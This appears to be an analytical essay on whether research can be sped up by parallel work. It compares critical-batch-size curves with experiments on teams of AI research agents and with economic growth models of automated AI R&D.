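Some computation is also hard to do in parallel. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) propose that many important machine-learning problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, need longer chains of successive computation, not just more parallel computation. They compare easy Sudoku puzzles, where a solver can fill in many blanks independently, with hard ones, where each blank depends on the others.

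They call a problem parallel if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with a number of gates that grows at most as a power of the input size N and a number of successive layers that grows at most as a power of log N. They call all other problems inherently serial. One of their examples is Rule 110, in which each cell in a row is on or off and eight fixed rules produce the next row from the current one. They argue that finding a cell's state in row N requires working through the rows before it.

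The hypothesis assumes that some problems with reasonably fast solutions are inherently serial. Most computer scientists believe this, but the paper doesn't prove it. Liu and colleagues also note that their argument concerns the worst case. Many practical instances may be easier, and an approximate answer computed in parallel may be good enough. An exponentially large circuit can also solve the problem with fewer layers.

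Experiments with language models support the hypothesis only in part. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* cites tests on mathematics problems in which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter ones that used the same total amount of text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that voting also fell well short of reasoning on tasks with many steps, but it cites earlier work in which voting was highly competitive in mathematics. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) found a more extreme case, in which one long chain can match exponentially many short ones on problems about whether a network connects two points. All these comparisons use voting, which doesn't divide up the work, so they may underestimate what a well-organised group could do.

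The hypothesis is about computers that have all the information from the start, whereas researchers have to find theirs by experiment. In the bug search, a computer could easily look through the test results for all million versions in parallel if they were already on file. The search takes 20 rounds only because a lone programmer doesn't have the results yet. The theorems about queries therefore don't depend on any unproven belief about computation, since even an infinitely fast computer would lack the results of tests that nobody has run.

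### Research problems of both kinds

The laboratories in the earlier example needed at least ten rounds because they could not tell which ingredient to adjust next until they had settled the current one. If they knew all ten ingredients at the start, and the ingredients did not affect one another, they could test all ten in the same round. The minimum number of runs would still be 250, but the minimum number of rounds would fall from ten to one, and the critical number of runs per round would rise from 25 to 250, even though the noise in each run would be the same.

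Screening a fixed list of compounds or settings resembles the bandit problems, so a few large rounds may be enough. Tracing the cause of a failure is more like the chain of questions. Many projects combine the two, so a large team may finish the screening quickly but still have to work through the chain one question at a time.

Real chains of experiments often need fewer rounds than the theorems suggest, because the theorems assume the worst case and researchers can guess results in advance. Suppose researchers predict each result correctly 90% of the time. They can run five experiments at once, designing each one on the assumption that their predictions for the earlier ones are right. On average, about four of the five will be useful. Guaranteeing four steps by preparing for every possible result would take 15 experiments, even if each had only two possible results. Predicting results well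 can therefore shorten a project more than running extra experiments can.

In another way, research can be harder than these theorems imply, because they assume that the searcher knows from the start which questions can be asked. If the next experiment needs an instrument nobody has thought of yet, or a concept that will only come out of the current results, a larger team cannot prepare for it by covering all the possibilities.

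It can also be hard to tell which kind of problem a field has. A long history of one discovery leading to the next may only reflect the methods researchers have used so far. Balkanski and Singer point out that the study of rounds had recently led to exponentially faster parallel methods for combinatorial optimization, which means choosing the best combination from a set of items. For convex functions, the theorems rule out any large speedup within their conditions, but most research fields have no such theorem, so a better method might still reduce the number of rounds.

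## Tests with parallel AI research agents

With AI agents, a laboratory can give the same project to one agent and then to sixteen. The best test would vary the width, meaning the number of agents or experiments running at once, the way Shallue and colleagues varied batch size. It would try many widths, tune the search strategy at each one, repeat every run, and record the rounds or hours needed to reach a fixed goal. None of the experiments below does all of this, but several do enough to give numerical results.

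### Reading off a critical width

If research follows the same curve as training, a project with n agents working at once takes

T(n) = T_min (1 + w/n)

where T_min is the time it would take with unlimited agents and w is the critical width, the counterpart of the critical batch size. Dividing T(1) by T(n) gives the speedup over a single agent, and rearranging gives the critical width:

w = n × (speedup − 1) / (n − speedup)

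The greatest possible speedup is 1 + w.

SkyPilot ran autoresearch overnight on 16 chips. The agent submitted about 910 experiments in 8 hours, and about 700 gave valid results. According to SkyPilot, it reached its best validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) about nine times as fast as a simulated run on one chip, which would have taken 72 hours. A ninefold speedup at width 16 implies a critical width of 16 × 8/7, or about 18, and a maximum speedup of about 19.

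A single ratio isn't enough to test the curve, because many other curves pass through the same point, including a power law with no ceiling, in which the speedup is n^0.79.

| Width | Speedup if the curve levels off | Speedup under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 16 | 9 | 9 |
| 64 | 15 | 27 |
| 1,024 | 19 | 243 |

### What the ninefold speedup measures

The 72-hour run was simulated. SkyPilot's agent ran about 90 experiments an hour, against about 10 for one chip, and this ninefold difference matches the speedup. At 10 an hour, 700 experiments take 70 hours, so the simulated run appears to be the same experiments run one after another. If so, the speedup is a measure of throughput. Sixteen chips working without gaps could have finished about 160 six-minute experiments an hour, so the speedup fell short of 16 because of idle chips and failed jobs, not because the experiments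 had stopped being informative.

A real agent with one chip would have run different experiments. SkyPilot reports that a lone agent tries one change, checks it and moves on, whereas the agent with 16 chips ran grids of 10 to 13 experiments at a time. In one wave it tested six network sizes, saw the trend and picked the best. A lone agent might have needed fewer experiments, since it could learn from each before choosing the next. Or it might have dropped the larger networks after one discouraging result and needed more experiments, as SkyPilot suggests. If it had needed half as many, the speedup would have been 4.5 and the critical width about 5. If it had needed 50% more, they would have been 13.5 and 80.

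Further improvement also got harder as the run went on. The first 200 or so experiments lowered the loss by 0.022, the next 500 by 0.007, and the last 210 by almost nothing. The speedup in reaching an early, easy loss may differ from the speedup in reaching the final one. Some of the late gains may have come from faster hardware rather than better code. Three of the chips were a faster model, and the agent noticed that identical code scored about 0.005 better on them because they fit more training into five minutes. SkyPilot makes the software that ran the test, so it had an interest in reporting a large speedup.

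### Elapsed time with robots and chips

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) timed real runs to a fixed goal with one, four or eight coding agents. Each agent had a two-armed robot and developed control programs for tasks that need dexterity. The agents started from the same code, tested their own ideas, and borrowed one another's improvements through a shared code repository. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the time to a perfect score fell from about five hours with one robot to about two hours with eight. For inserting pins into holes, it fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

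The Push-T times imply a critical width of only about 2 and a minimum time of about 1.6 hours, so a fleet of 16 would still need about 1.8 hours. Part of this limit comes from agents having to keep up with one another. In larger fleets, agents spent more of their time summarising one another's work and the robots stood idle more. The text the agents processed per minute grew roughly in proportion to fleet size up to four robots, then rose sharply at eight.

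*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system of cooperating agents of the same name and measures how extra chips speed up its experiments when the agents stay the same. An experiment in training a small language model took 9.7 minutes on average with one chip, 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four. Fitting the curve to the one-chip and four-chip times predicts 6.2 minutes for two chips, close to the measured 6.4. The floor here comes from the time the agents spend reasoning between experiments, not from noisy gradients. Gao and colleagues expect to lower it by starting the next queued experiment as soon as a chip is free.

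In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents with specialised roles completed experiments about 8 times as fast as one agent, and ten identical agents about 7.4 times as fast.

| Test | What got faster | Width | Speedup | Implied critical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyPilot | Reaching the best loss (against a simulated run) | 16 | 9 | 18 |
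| Xiao and colleagues, Push-T | Reaching a perfect score | 8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues, pins | Reaching near-perfect success | 8 | at least 2.25 | at least 1.7 |
| Gao and colleagues | Completing one experiment | 4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Ten specialists | Completing experiments | 10 | 8 | 35 |
| Ten identical agents | Completing experiments | 10 | 7.4 | 25 |

Only the two robot rows compare how long it actually took to reach a fixed goal. The others mostly describe queues and idle chips, which better software can change. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes an extreme case, a system that ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once. Agents had reserved every chip and about five requests were waiting for each, yet the chips were busy only about 13% of the time, because each reservation also covered work that didn't need a chip. After engineers restarted the system with several fixes,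 the same chips evaluated 3.6 times as many candidates per hour. The engineers had not varied the number of agents, but adding more would probably just have lengthened the queue.

None of these tests shows how much of the work has to be done in order. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) set that share in advance, using coding tasks that were 90%, 50% or 20% divisible. Amdahl's law gives these tasks critical widths of 9, 1 and 0.25. Teams generally gained more from extra members on the more divisible tasks, although the gain also depended on which language model the agents used.

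### Counting experiments instead of rounds

The main claim for AutoScientists' speed is that it reached a loss of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while a single autoresearch agent took 65. Experiments correspond to training samples, not steps, and under the 2018 formula working in parallel should never reduce the number of samples needed. The gain, if real, therefore comes from choosing experiments better. In AutoScientists, some agents only analyse results and propose experiments, and the others criticise the proposals before anyone runs them.

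The ratio is also fragile, because when progress is slow, a tiny difference in loss can mean a large difference in the number of experiments. Gao and colleagues ran AutoScientists on this task three times. One of the other runs reached 0.978 only at about experiment 48, and the other ended at 0.9795 after 64 experiments.

A second comparison varied the number of agents and came closer to counting rounds. There weren't enough chips to run all the agents at once, so the agents took turns, and the researchers projected how many rounds each run would have taken if they had all worked simultaneously. The projections match the number of experiments divided by the total number of agents. That total includes analysts, who don't run experiments, so the table also shows the number of experiments divided by the number of agents who do.

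| Crew | Agents running experiments | Experiments | Projected rounds | Rounds if analysts don't count | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 51 | 26 | 51 | 0.9777 |
| 4 | 2 | 38 | 10 | 19 | 0.9778 |
| 9 | 6 | 71 | 8 | 12 | 0.9777 |
| 14 | 9 | 50 | 4 | 6 | 0.9821 |

A curve through the first and third rows of the fifth column has a critical width of about 12 agents, but it predicts 27 or 28 rounds for the crew of four, which took only 19. These round counts cover whole runs, but the crew of nine had reached its final loss by about experiment 45. If we count only those experiments and assume that the crew of two needed all 51 of its experiments, the speedup is 6.8 with six agents running experiments. No critical width can produce that speedup, because the formula never allows a speedup greater than the number of agents running experiments.

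Because the agents took turns, each could read the results of earlier agents, which gave larger crews an advantage they would not have if the agents worked simultaneously. Even so, the crew of 14 finished with a loss 0.0044 higher than the others, about six times the typical variation between identical runs. On a task predicting how mutations affect a viral protein, the correlation between predicted and true rankings fell steadily as the crew grew, from 0.87 with two agents to 0.51 with 14. On a drug-safety task, the crew of nine did best.

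### Four agents, eight times as fast

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest data on both width and time. Its agents compete in 30 past machine-learning contests, and the score is the average percentile they would have reached among the human entrants. Each agent has its own chip. Whenever an agent is free, it takes one or two earlier solutions from a shared pool, preferring the highest-ranked, improves or combines them, and adds the result to the pool. The agents don't work in rounds, so none has to wait for the others.

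| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents scored as well in three hours as one agent did in 24, an eightfold speedup from four times as many agents. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think a varied pool keeps the search from getting stuck on one approach. If so, a single agent might recover some of the difference by keeping a more varied pool. The speedup is also uncertain, because a single agent's score rises so slowly that changing the four agents' score by one standard error would put the speedup anywhere from about 4 to 14.

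Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran two agents and fitted one formula to all the data. With N agents, t hours and base-10 logarithms, it is

score = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

The equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the scores. Solving it for time gives the hours each number of agents would need to match a single agent.

| Agents | Matching one agent's 3 hours | Matching one agent's 24 hours | Matching one agent's 72 hours |
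|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 72 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

Eight agents are about 4 times as fast as one on the easiest target, 10 times on the middle one and 17 times on the hardest. On the easiest target, returns seem to diminish as they do on the training curve. On the harder targets, two agents are three or four times as fast as one, whereas on the training curve, doubling the batch size at most doubles the speed.

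The two curves also differ at large widths, because the training curve has a minimum time, whereas the time in the logarithmic formula keeps falling, though extremely slowly. By that formula, matching what one agent does in 24 hours would take 62 agents working for an hour, about 1,300 working for half an hour, or some 400,000 working for a quarter of an hour. Past a few dozen agents, the difference between this slow decline and a fixed minimum would hardly matter in practice.

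The fitted formula can't show whether these contests have a minimum time that adding agents can't shorten. Hambardzumyan and colleagues required in advance that the score approach 100 as the number of agents grows, however short the time, which rules out such a minimum. Many of the contests must have one, since some experiments run for hours, and the measured scores may reflect it. After 24 and 72 hours, eight agents did no better than four to within the margin of error, whereas the formula predicts a gap of about 4 points.

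The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of chip time. With 24 chip-hours, it predicts that four agents working for six hours will do better than one agent working for 24, whereas the 2018 formula predicts the opposite. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the difference to their particular system and don't expect it to hold for teams of agents in general.

Without the shared pool, eight agents that each started from scratch, with the best solution kept at the end, did well at first and then levelled off near the score of one agent (last row of the first table in this subsection). Consistent scoring mattered as much as the shared pool. When the agents graded their own solutions on their own test data, eight of them reached 56.3 after 72 hours, slightly less than after 24 hours. With noisy scores, a longer search made it more likely that a solution would be chosen because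 of a lucky score.

### Equal budgets and equal hours

Comparing one agent with several that split the same total budget shows whether splitting the work wastes any of it. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with four independent agents, three times for each task. On a programming contest, the four agents' best score averaged 21% higher than the single agent's. On training a small language model, both arrangements finished at an average loss of 0.980.

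The lack of gain is consistent with perfect scaling, in which parallel agents get equal results for equal total cost in less time. Four agents running at once on a quarter of the budget each could have finished in roughly a quarter of the time. But all of these searches tended to flatten out well before the budget ran out, so we can't tell from the equal final scores how quickly either arrangement reached them.

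Much of the 21% gain on the contest is probably due to chance. The single agent's scores had a standard deviation of about a quarter of their average. Keeping the best of four such attempts would raise the average score by about 27% if each attempt had the full budget. The language-model runs varied by only 0.3%, so picking the best one could add little.

The agents' memory caused part of the flattening. As their sessions grew longer, they made smaller edits and reasoned less. Tan and colleagues found that progress resumed when they periodically wiped every agent's memory and restarted from the best solution so far. Four agents that shared their solutions and had their memories wiped this way reached 0.961 on the language model. A single agent with a long memory is therefore a weak baseline that exaggerates the benefit of running agents in parallel.

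Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, from speeding up programs to writing formal proofs. Every agent worked for 12 hours, so they measured the quality of the result, not the time taken to reach it. When the agents worked alone and the best result was kept, 50 agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain from 100 agents. Putting all the agents in one team helped up to a point, but on all four tasks where they tried this, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64.

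Ten separate teams of ten beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks in that comparison, by 8% to 30%. Wang and colleagues explain this with the formula for the best of many attempts. On one machine-learning task, a lone agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten scored 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. Under a normal distribution, the best of 100 agents would score about 82 and the best of ten teams about 92. Working together raises the average score, and keeping several teams separate preserves enough variation for picking the best to help.

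One of their comparisons does involve time. On the same task, a lone agent averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12, while a team of two averaged 5.4 points more than a lone agent after 6 hours. For the same number of agent-hours, then, adding a second agent here too raised the score more than doubling the first agent's hours.

Parallelism may also help more at some stages of a task than at others. *W&D* (2026) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and found that making several searches at once reduced the number of turns they needed. Starting with many parallel searches and narrowing down later worked better than keeping the number constant or increasing it. Batch-size schedules usually go the other way, from small to large. The difference may arise because an agent starting a search, unlike a network starting to train, has no obvious direction to follow.

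### When extra experiments go to waste

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5 got worse results when it could run experiments in parallel. The agent was asked to improve on the methods of five published papers. Its average score was 39% of the papers' own results without a tool for launching several jobs and checking on them, and 13% with it. On one task, the agent started three jobs, found their logs empty, concluded that they had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. It had a single chip in both cases, so the parallel jobs had no extra hardware. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and the newer agent in SkyPilot's test kept track of 16 chips overnight, so the failure is better evidence about that agent than about parallel research.

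Duplicate ideas are a more lasting problem. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that across more than 20 attempts at one of the tasks, every method followed the same template under a different name. When Gao and colleagues cut off all sharing among six AutoScientists agents, five made the same first discovery within their first two experiments. The researchers estimate that such repeats used about a third of the budget.

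These experiments also suggest that the useful number of agents depends heavily on how they work together. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the part of their formula that governs the number of agents and recalibrated the rest for a newer language model, using only one and two agents. The recalibrated formula predicted the scores of eight agents to within about 4 points, which suggests that the fixed part depends more on the organisation of the team than on the model. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organising parallel agents that make programs for graphics chips run faster. Agents that shared their findings and had specialised roles produced programs with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than those of independent agents, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that only shared findings. Sharing without roles was therefore sometimes worse than not sharing,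 perhaps because it drew the agents toward the same ideas.

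## What growth models assume about parallel research

The tests that varied the number of AI agents stopped at about a hundred, but forecasts of AI progress involve far larger numbers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI systems as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's systems. To forecast what so many researchers would achieve, economists use a formula from growth theory that sets no upper limit on the speed of research.

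### Stepping on toes

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard formula in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI software in this form:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of technology (such as the efficiency of AI software), E is research effort (often measured by the number of researchers), and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress because some of them duplicate one another's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

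If the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 62% when λ = 0.7 and by 41% when λ = 0.5. The percentage is the same whether a field grows from 10 researchers to 20 or from 10 million to 20 million. Returns diminish, but under this formula enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Chan and colleagues point out that the formula breaks down in the limit, where infinite labour would bring infinite progress in finite time. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware speed is limited.

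### Estimates of λ for AI research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's (2025) estimates for three fields of AI research. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that ten times as many researchers make progress 25 times as fast, so adding researchers would make each one more productive. It is hard to believe that this holds at every scale. Computing power grew alongside the workforce in these fields, and Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of the returns to research may attribute gains to researchers that came from extra chips. Ho and Whitfill also measure the workforce by counting authors of published papers, which can miss people in neighbouring fields.

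*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) limits λ to values between 0 and 1 but does not estimate it separately, because the data identify it only jointly with other parameters. Suppose software quality and the number of researchers have both grown steadily by 50% a year. For growth to stay steady, the extra researchers must have exactly offset the rising difficulty of ideas. So λ equals β, but both could be 1 or both could be 0.5. If the number of researchers then suddenly grew a hundredfold, progress would become 100 times as fast with λ = 1 but only 10 times as fast with λ = 0.5.

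Many forecasters need only the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Once AI systems do all the research, and better software lets a laboratory run proportionally more of them, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises over time if λ/β is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of this ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9, although counting compute as a separate input cuts one of their estimates by a factor of about three, to below 1. Tadepalli divides AI progress into efficiency (research output per unit of compute) and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do), and finds that progress accelerates only if the returns to both are above 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and progress accelerates in 49% of simulations.

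All these calculations hold λ fixed while the number of researchers grows enormously. Tadepalli's efficiency figure is proportional to λ, so it would drop below 1 if λ were 7% lower in a much larger workforce.

### Two curves that meet at 10,000 researchers

On the critical-batch curve, λ falls as a field grows. The table gives the speed of research relative to a single researcher's, for a power law with λ = 0.5 and for a field with a critical batch size of 100. Here each researcher contributes one experiment per round.

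| Researchers | Power law, λ = 0.5 | Critical-batch curve, B_crit = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 92 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 101 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 101 |

The curves give the same research speed for one researcher and for 10,000, but at a million researchers they differ by a factor of ten.

To compare the curves at a single scale, we can calculate the exponent that an economist would measure there, meaning the percentage gain in speed from 1% more researchers. The time to reach a goal is proportional to 1 + B_crit/B, so speed is proportional to B/(B + B_crit). Differentiating the logarithm of speed with respect to the logarithm of B gives

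local exponent = B_crit / (B + B_crit)

The exponent is 0.91 when a field is a tenth of its critical size, 0.5 at its critical size and 0.09 at ten times that size. A measured λ of 0.5 therefore fits a field at its critical size and correctly predicts the effect of adding a few researchers, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens in a field a hundred times as large.

Nor is the critical-batch curve the only one with a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which research needs both labour and compute, and neither can fully replace the other. With compute fixed and a substitution parameter, ρ, of −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. If labour and compute have equal weight, the formula is

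speed = (½ + ½ × n^(−0.2))^(−5)

where n is the number of researchers as a multiple of today's. Its limit is 2⁵, or 32, and its local exponent today is exactly 0.5. So three models can agree on what economists would measure now and still give very different forecasts:

| Increase in researchers | Power law | Fixed compute | Critical-batch curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 1.98 |
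| 10,000 times | 100 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 2 |

On the critical-batch curve, a field's local exponent λ alone determines how much faster adding researchers can make it. The field already works at a fraction 1 − λ of its top speed, so it can become at most 1/(1 − λ) times as fast. The limit is 1.4 times its current speed for an exponent of 0.3, 3.3 times for 0.7 and ten times for 0.9. An exponent of 1.40 cannot occur on this curve.

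The power law is sometimes right, however. In the earlier example of picking the best of many attempts with heavy-tailed values, the expected best value grew with the square root of the number of attempts at every scale. If research is mostly a search for rare great successes, λ = 0.5 could hold over a very wide range.

### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell accepts the standard formula but changes what counts as research effort. Effective effort is the scarcer of two inputs, the available researchers and chips or the parallelization technology needed to divide, coordinate and combine their work. Extra researchers add to effective effort up to a ceiling and add nothing beyond it, which is a more abrupt limit than the gradual bend in the critical-batch curve. One example of parallelization technology is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which lets a single project use more compute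 at once.

Trammell considers whether enough chips could run every possible experiment at once and pick the best result. If each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

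In practice, AI research has two narrower bottlenecks, serial depth and coordination. Serial depth is the part of each experiment that has to happen in order, which only something like faster chips can shorten. Coordination matters because a million AI researchers are useful only if they make plans that don't overlap and learn from one another's results. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when machines replace people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Further improvements would have to come from research that faces the same limits.

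Growth after automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort, the conventional forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

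Putting such a ceiling into Chan and colleagues' equation shows how much the cases differ. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and that each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers. The table instead starts with more AI researchers than the ceiling allows, so only the ceiling matters.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software quality | Change in growth rate per doubling | Outcome |
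|---|---|---|
| 100% | +31% | Progress ten times as fast after about 1.5 years |
| 80% | +13% | Progress ten times as fast after about 3 years |
| 65% | 0% | Steady exponential growth |
| 40% | −20% | Progress slows down |

Nobody knows which row describes AI research. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate work or interfere with one another, and how much better coordination tools change that size. Fixing the problem and the period is meant to separate the limits of parallel work (λ) from the growing difficulty of finding ideas (β), which are mixed together in historical data. The tests with one to eight agents on machine-learning contests were a small version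 of this experiment, but they didn't vary the investment in coordination.

### A rising ceiling hides in the historical record

In the batch-size analogy, parallelization technology that cuts the number of successive rounds corresponds to a better optimizer, which makes little difference until the batch is large. Likewise, a better way to organise parallel work would help a field far below its critical size very little. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, the historical record contains little information about the limit on parallel research.

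An estimate of λ from a field's history could even be misleading. Suppose 100 researchers need 20 months to solve a certain kind of problem, 10 for rounds that must happen one after another and 10 for work they can share. Years later the field has 1,000 researchers, who finish the shared part in one month, and better tools have cut the successive rounds to one month too. The same kind of problem now takes two months. Ten times as many researchers are ten times as fast, so an economist would conclude that λ = 1 and expect 100,000 researchers to be a hundred times as fast again. But if the field suddenly grew to that size with the same tools, the problem would still take just over one month, which is only about a twofold speedup.

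### Feedback from the rest of the economy

Other growth models give reasons to expect an explosion anyway. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Automation strengthens this technological feedback loop and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

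Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. But the bottlenecks they consider are tasks that AI can't yet do, and a laboratory could automate every task and still have to wait for its experiments. The network may also reduce this waiting, because progress in chip design could shorten software researchers' experiments. This again raises Trammell's question of whether it would shorten them fast enough.

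Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addresses waiting more directly. It names two main obstacles: fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and each new generation of AI takes months to train. It argues that both experiments and training runs could keep getting faster, because better algorithms have made them more efficient in the past. Chan and colleagues count training time as a separate obstacle and say that direct evidence on it is lacking. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote a paper with seven other economists. METR (2026) described that paper's calibration as "very loose" and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

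### Faster and better researchers

Automation would bring better and faster researchers, as well as more of them. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp, which resembles a future leading AI company, has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none better than NormalCorp's median, and a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all world-class, and 50 years, which represents AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people.

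Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of the time. The step up to AutomatedCorp is similar or larger, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why returns to labour run out just at the level of human companies. Aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do could use the same argument to predict that a company like NormalCorp would make much faster progress than theirs, and they would be right.

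They also discuss why the two steps might differ. People can get little done in a week, and losing the few best researchers may hurt more than gaining thousands like them helps. The reason most relevant here is that parallel work becomes less efficient as the workforce grows. To allow for this, they increased staff only fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp but fiftyfold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. This amounts to assuming λ = 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and λ = 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000.

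With these exponents, the extra staff at AutomatedCorp make research about 3.2 times as fast, compared with 15 times if λ stayed at 0.7. A critical-batch curve that matches the assumed gain between 800 and 4,000 people has a critical size of about 4,400, and it gives a speedup of only 2.0 for the growth beyond 4,000. But if the effects of numbers, speed and skill multiply, replacing 3.2 with 2.0 lowers the best guess from twentyfold to about thirteenfold. Most of the speedup in this argument comes from faster and better researchers, so a strict limit on parallel work does not remove it.

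Trammell agrees that automation could help in ways other than adding researchers. AI researchers could develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and they would not leave to found competitors. Today's AIs make similar mistakes to one another, which could slow research, just as a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, however, and Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the problem of similar mistakes has been solved.

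Thinking faster does not shorten an experiment, though, and Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp might have from running long computations over its 50 years. Suppose a round of research takes four weeks, two for thinking and coding and two for waiting on results. Researchers who think and code 50 times as fast would finish it in just over two weeks, not quite doubling their overall speed. If waiting takes up only a tenth of the round, they would be 8.5 times as fast overall. After the 3.2-fold gain from the number of researchers, reaching the guessed twentyfold speedup requires a further factor of about 6.2. Faster thinking and coding alone could provide that only if waiting takes up no more than about a seventh of a round.

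Better researchers could supply some of the rest because they would need fewer rounds. Waiting times may also fall. Greenblatt and Lifland expect that by then, training a model roughly as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, might take a week on 100 chips, so tests on fairly capable models would need little compute. Experiments on the largest models would still take much longer, so the speedup would depend on how often researchers need them.
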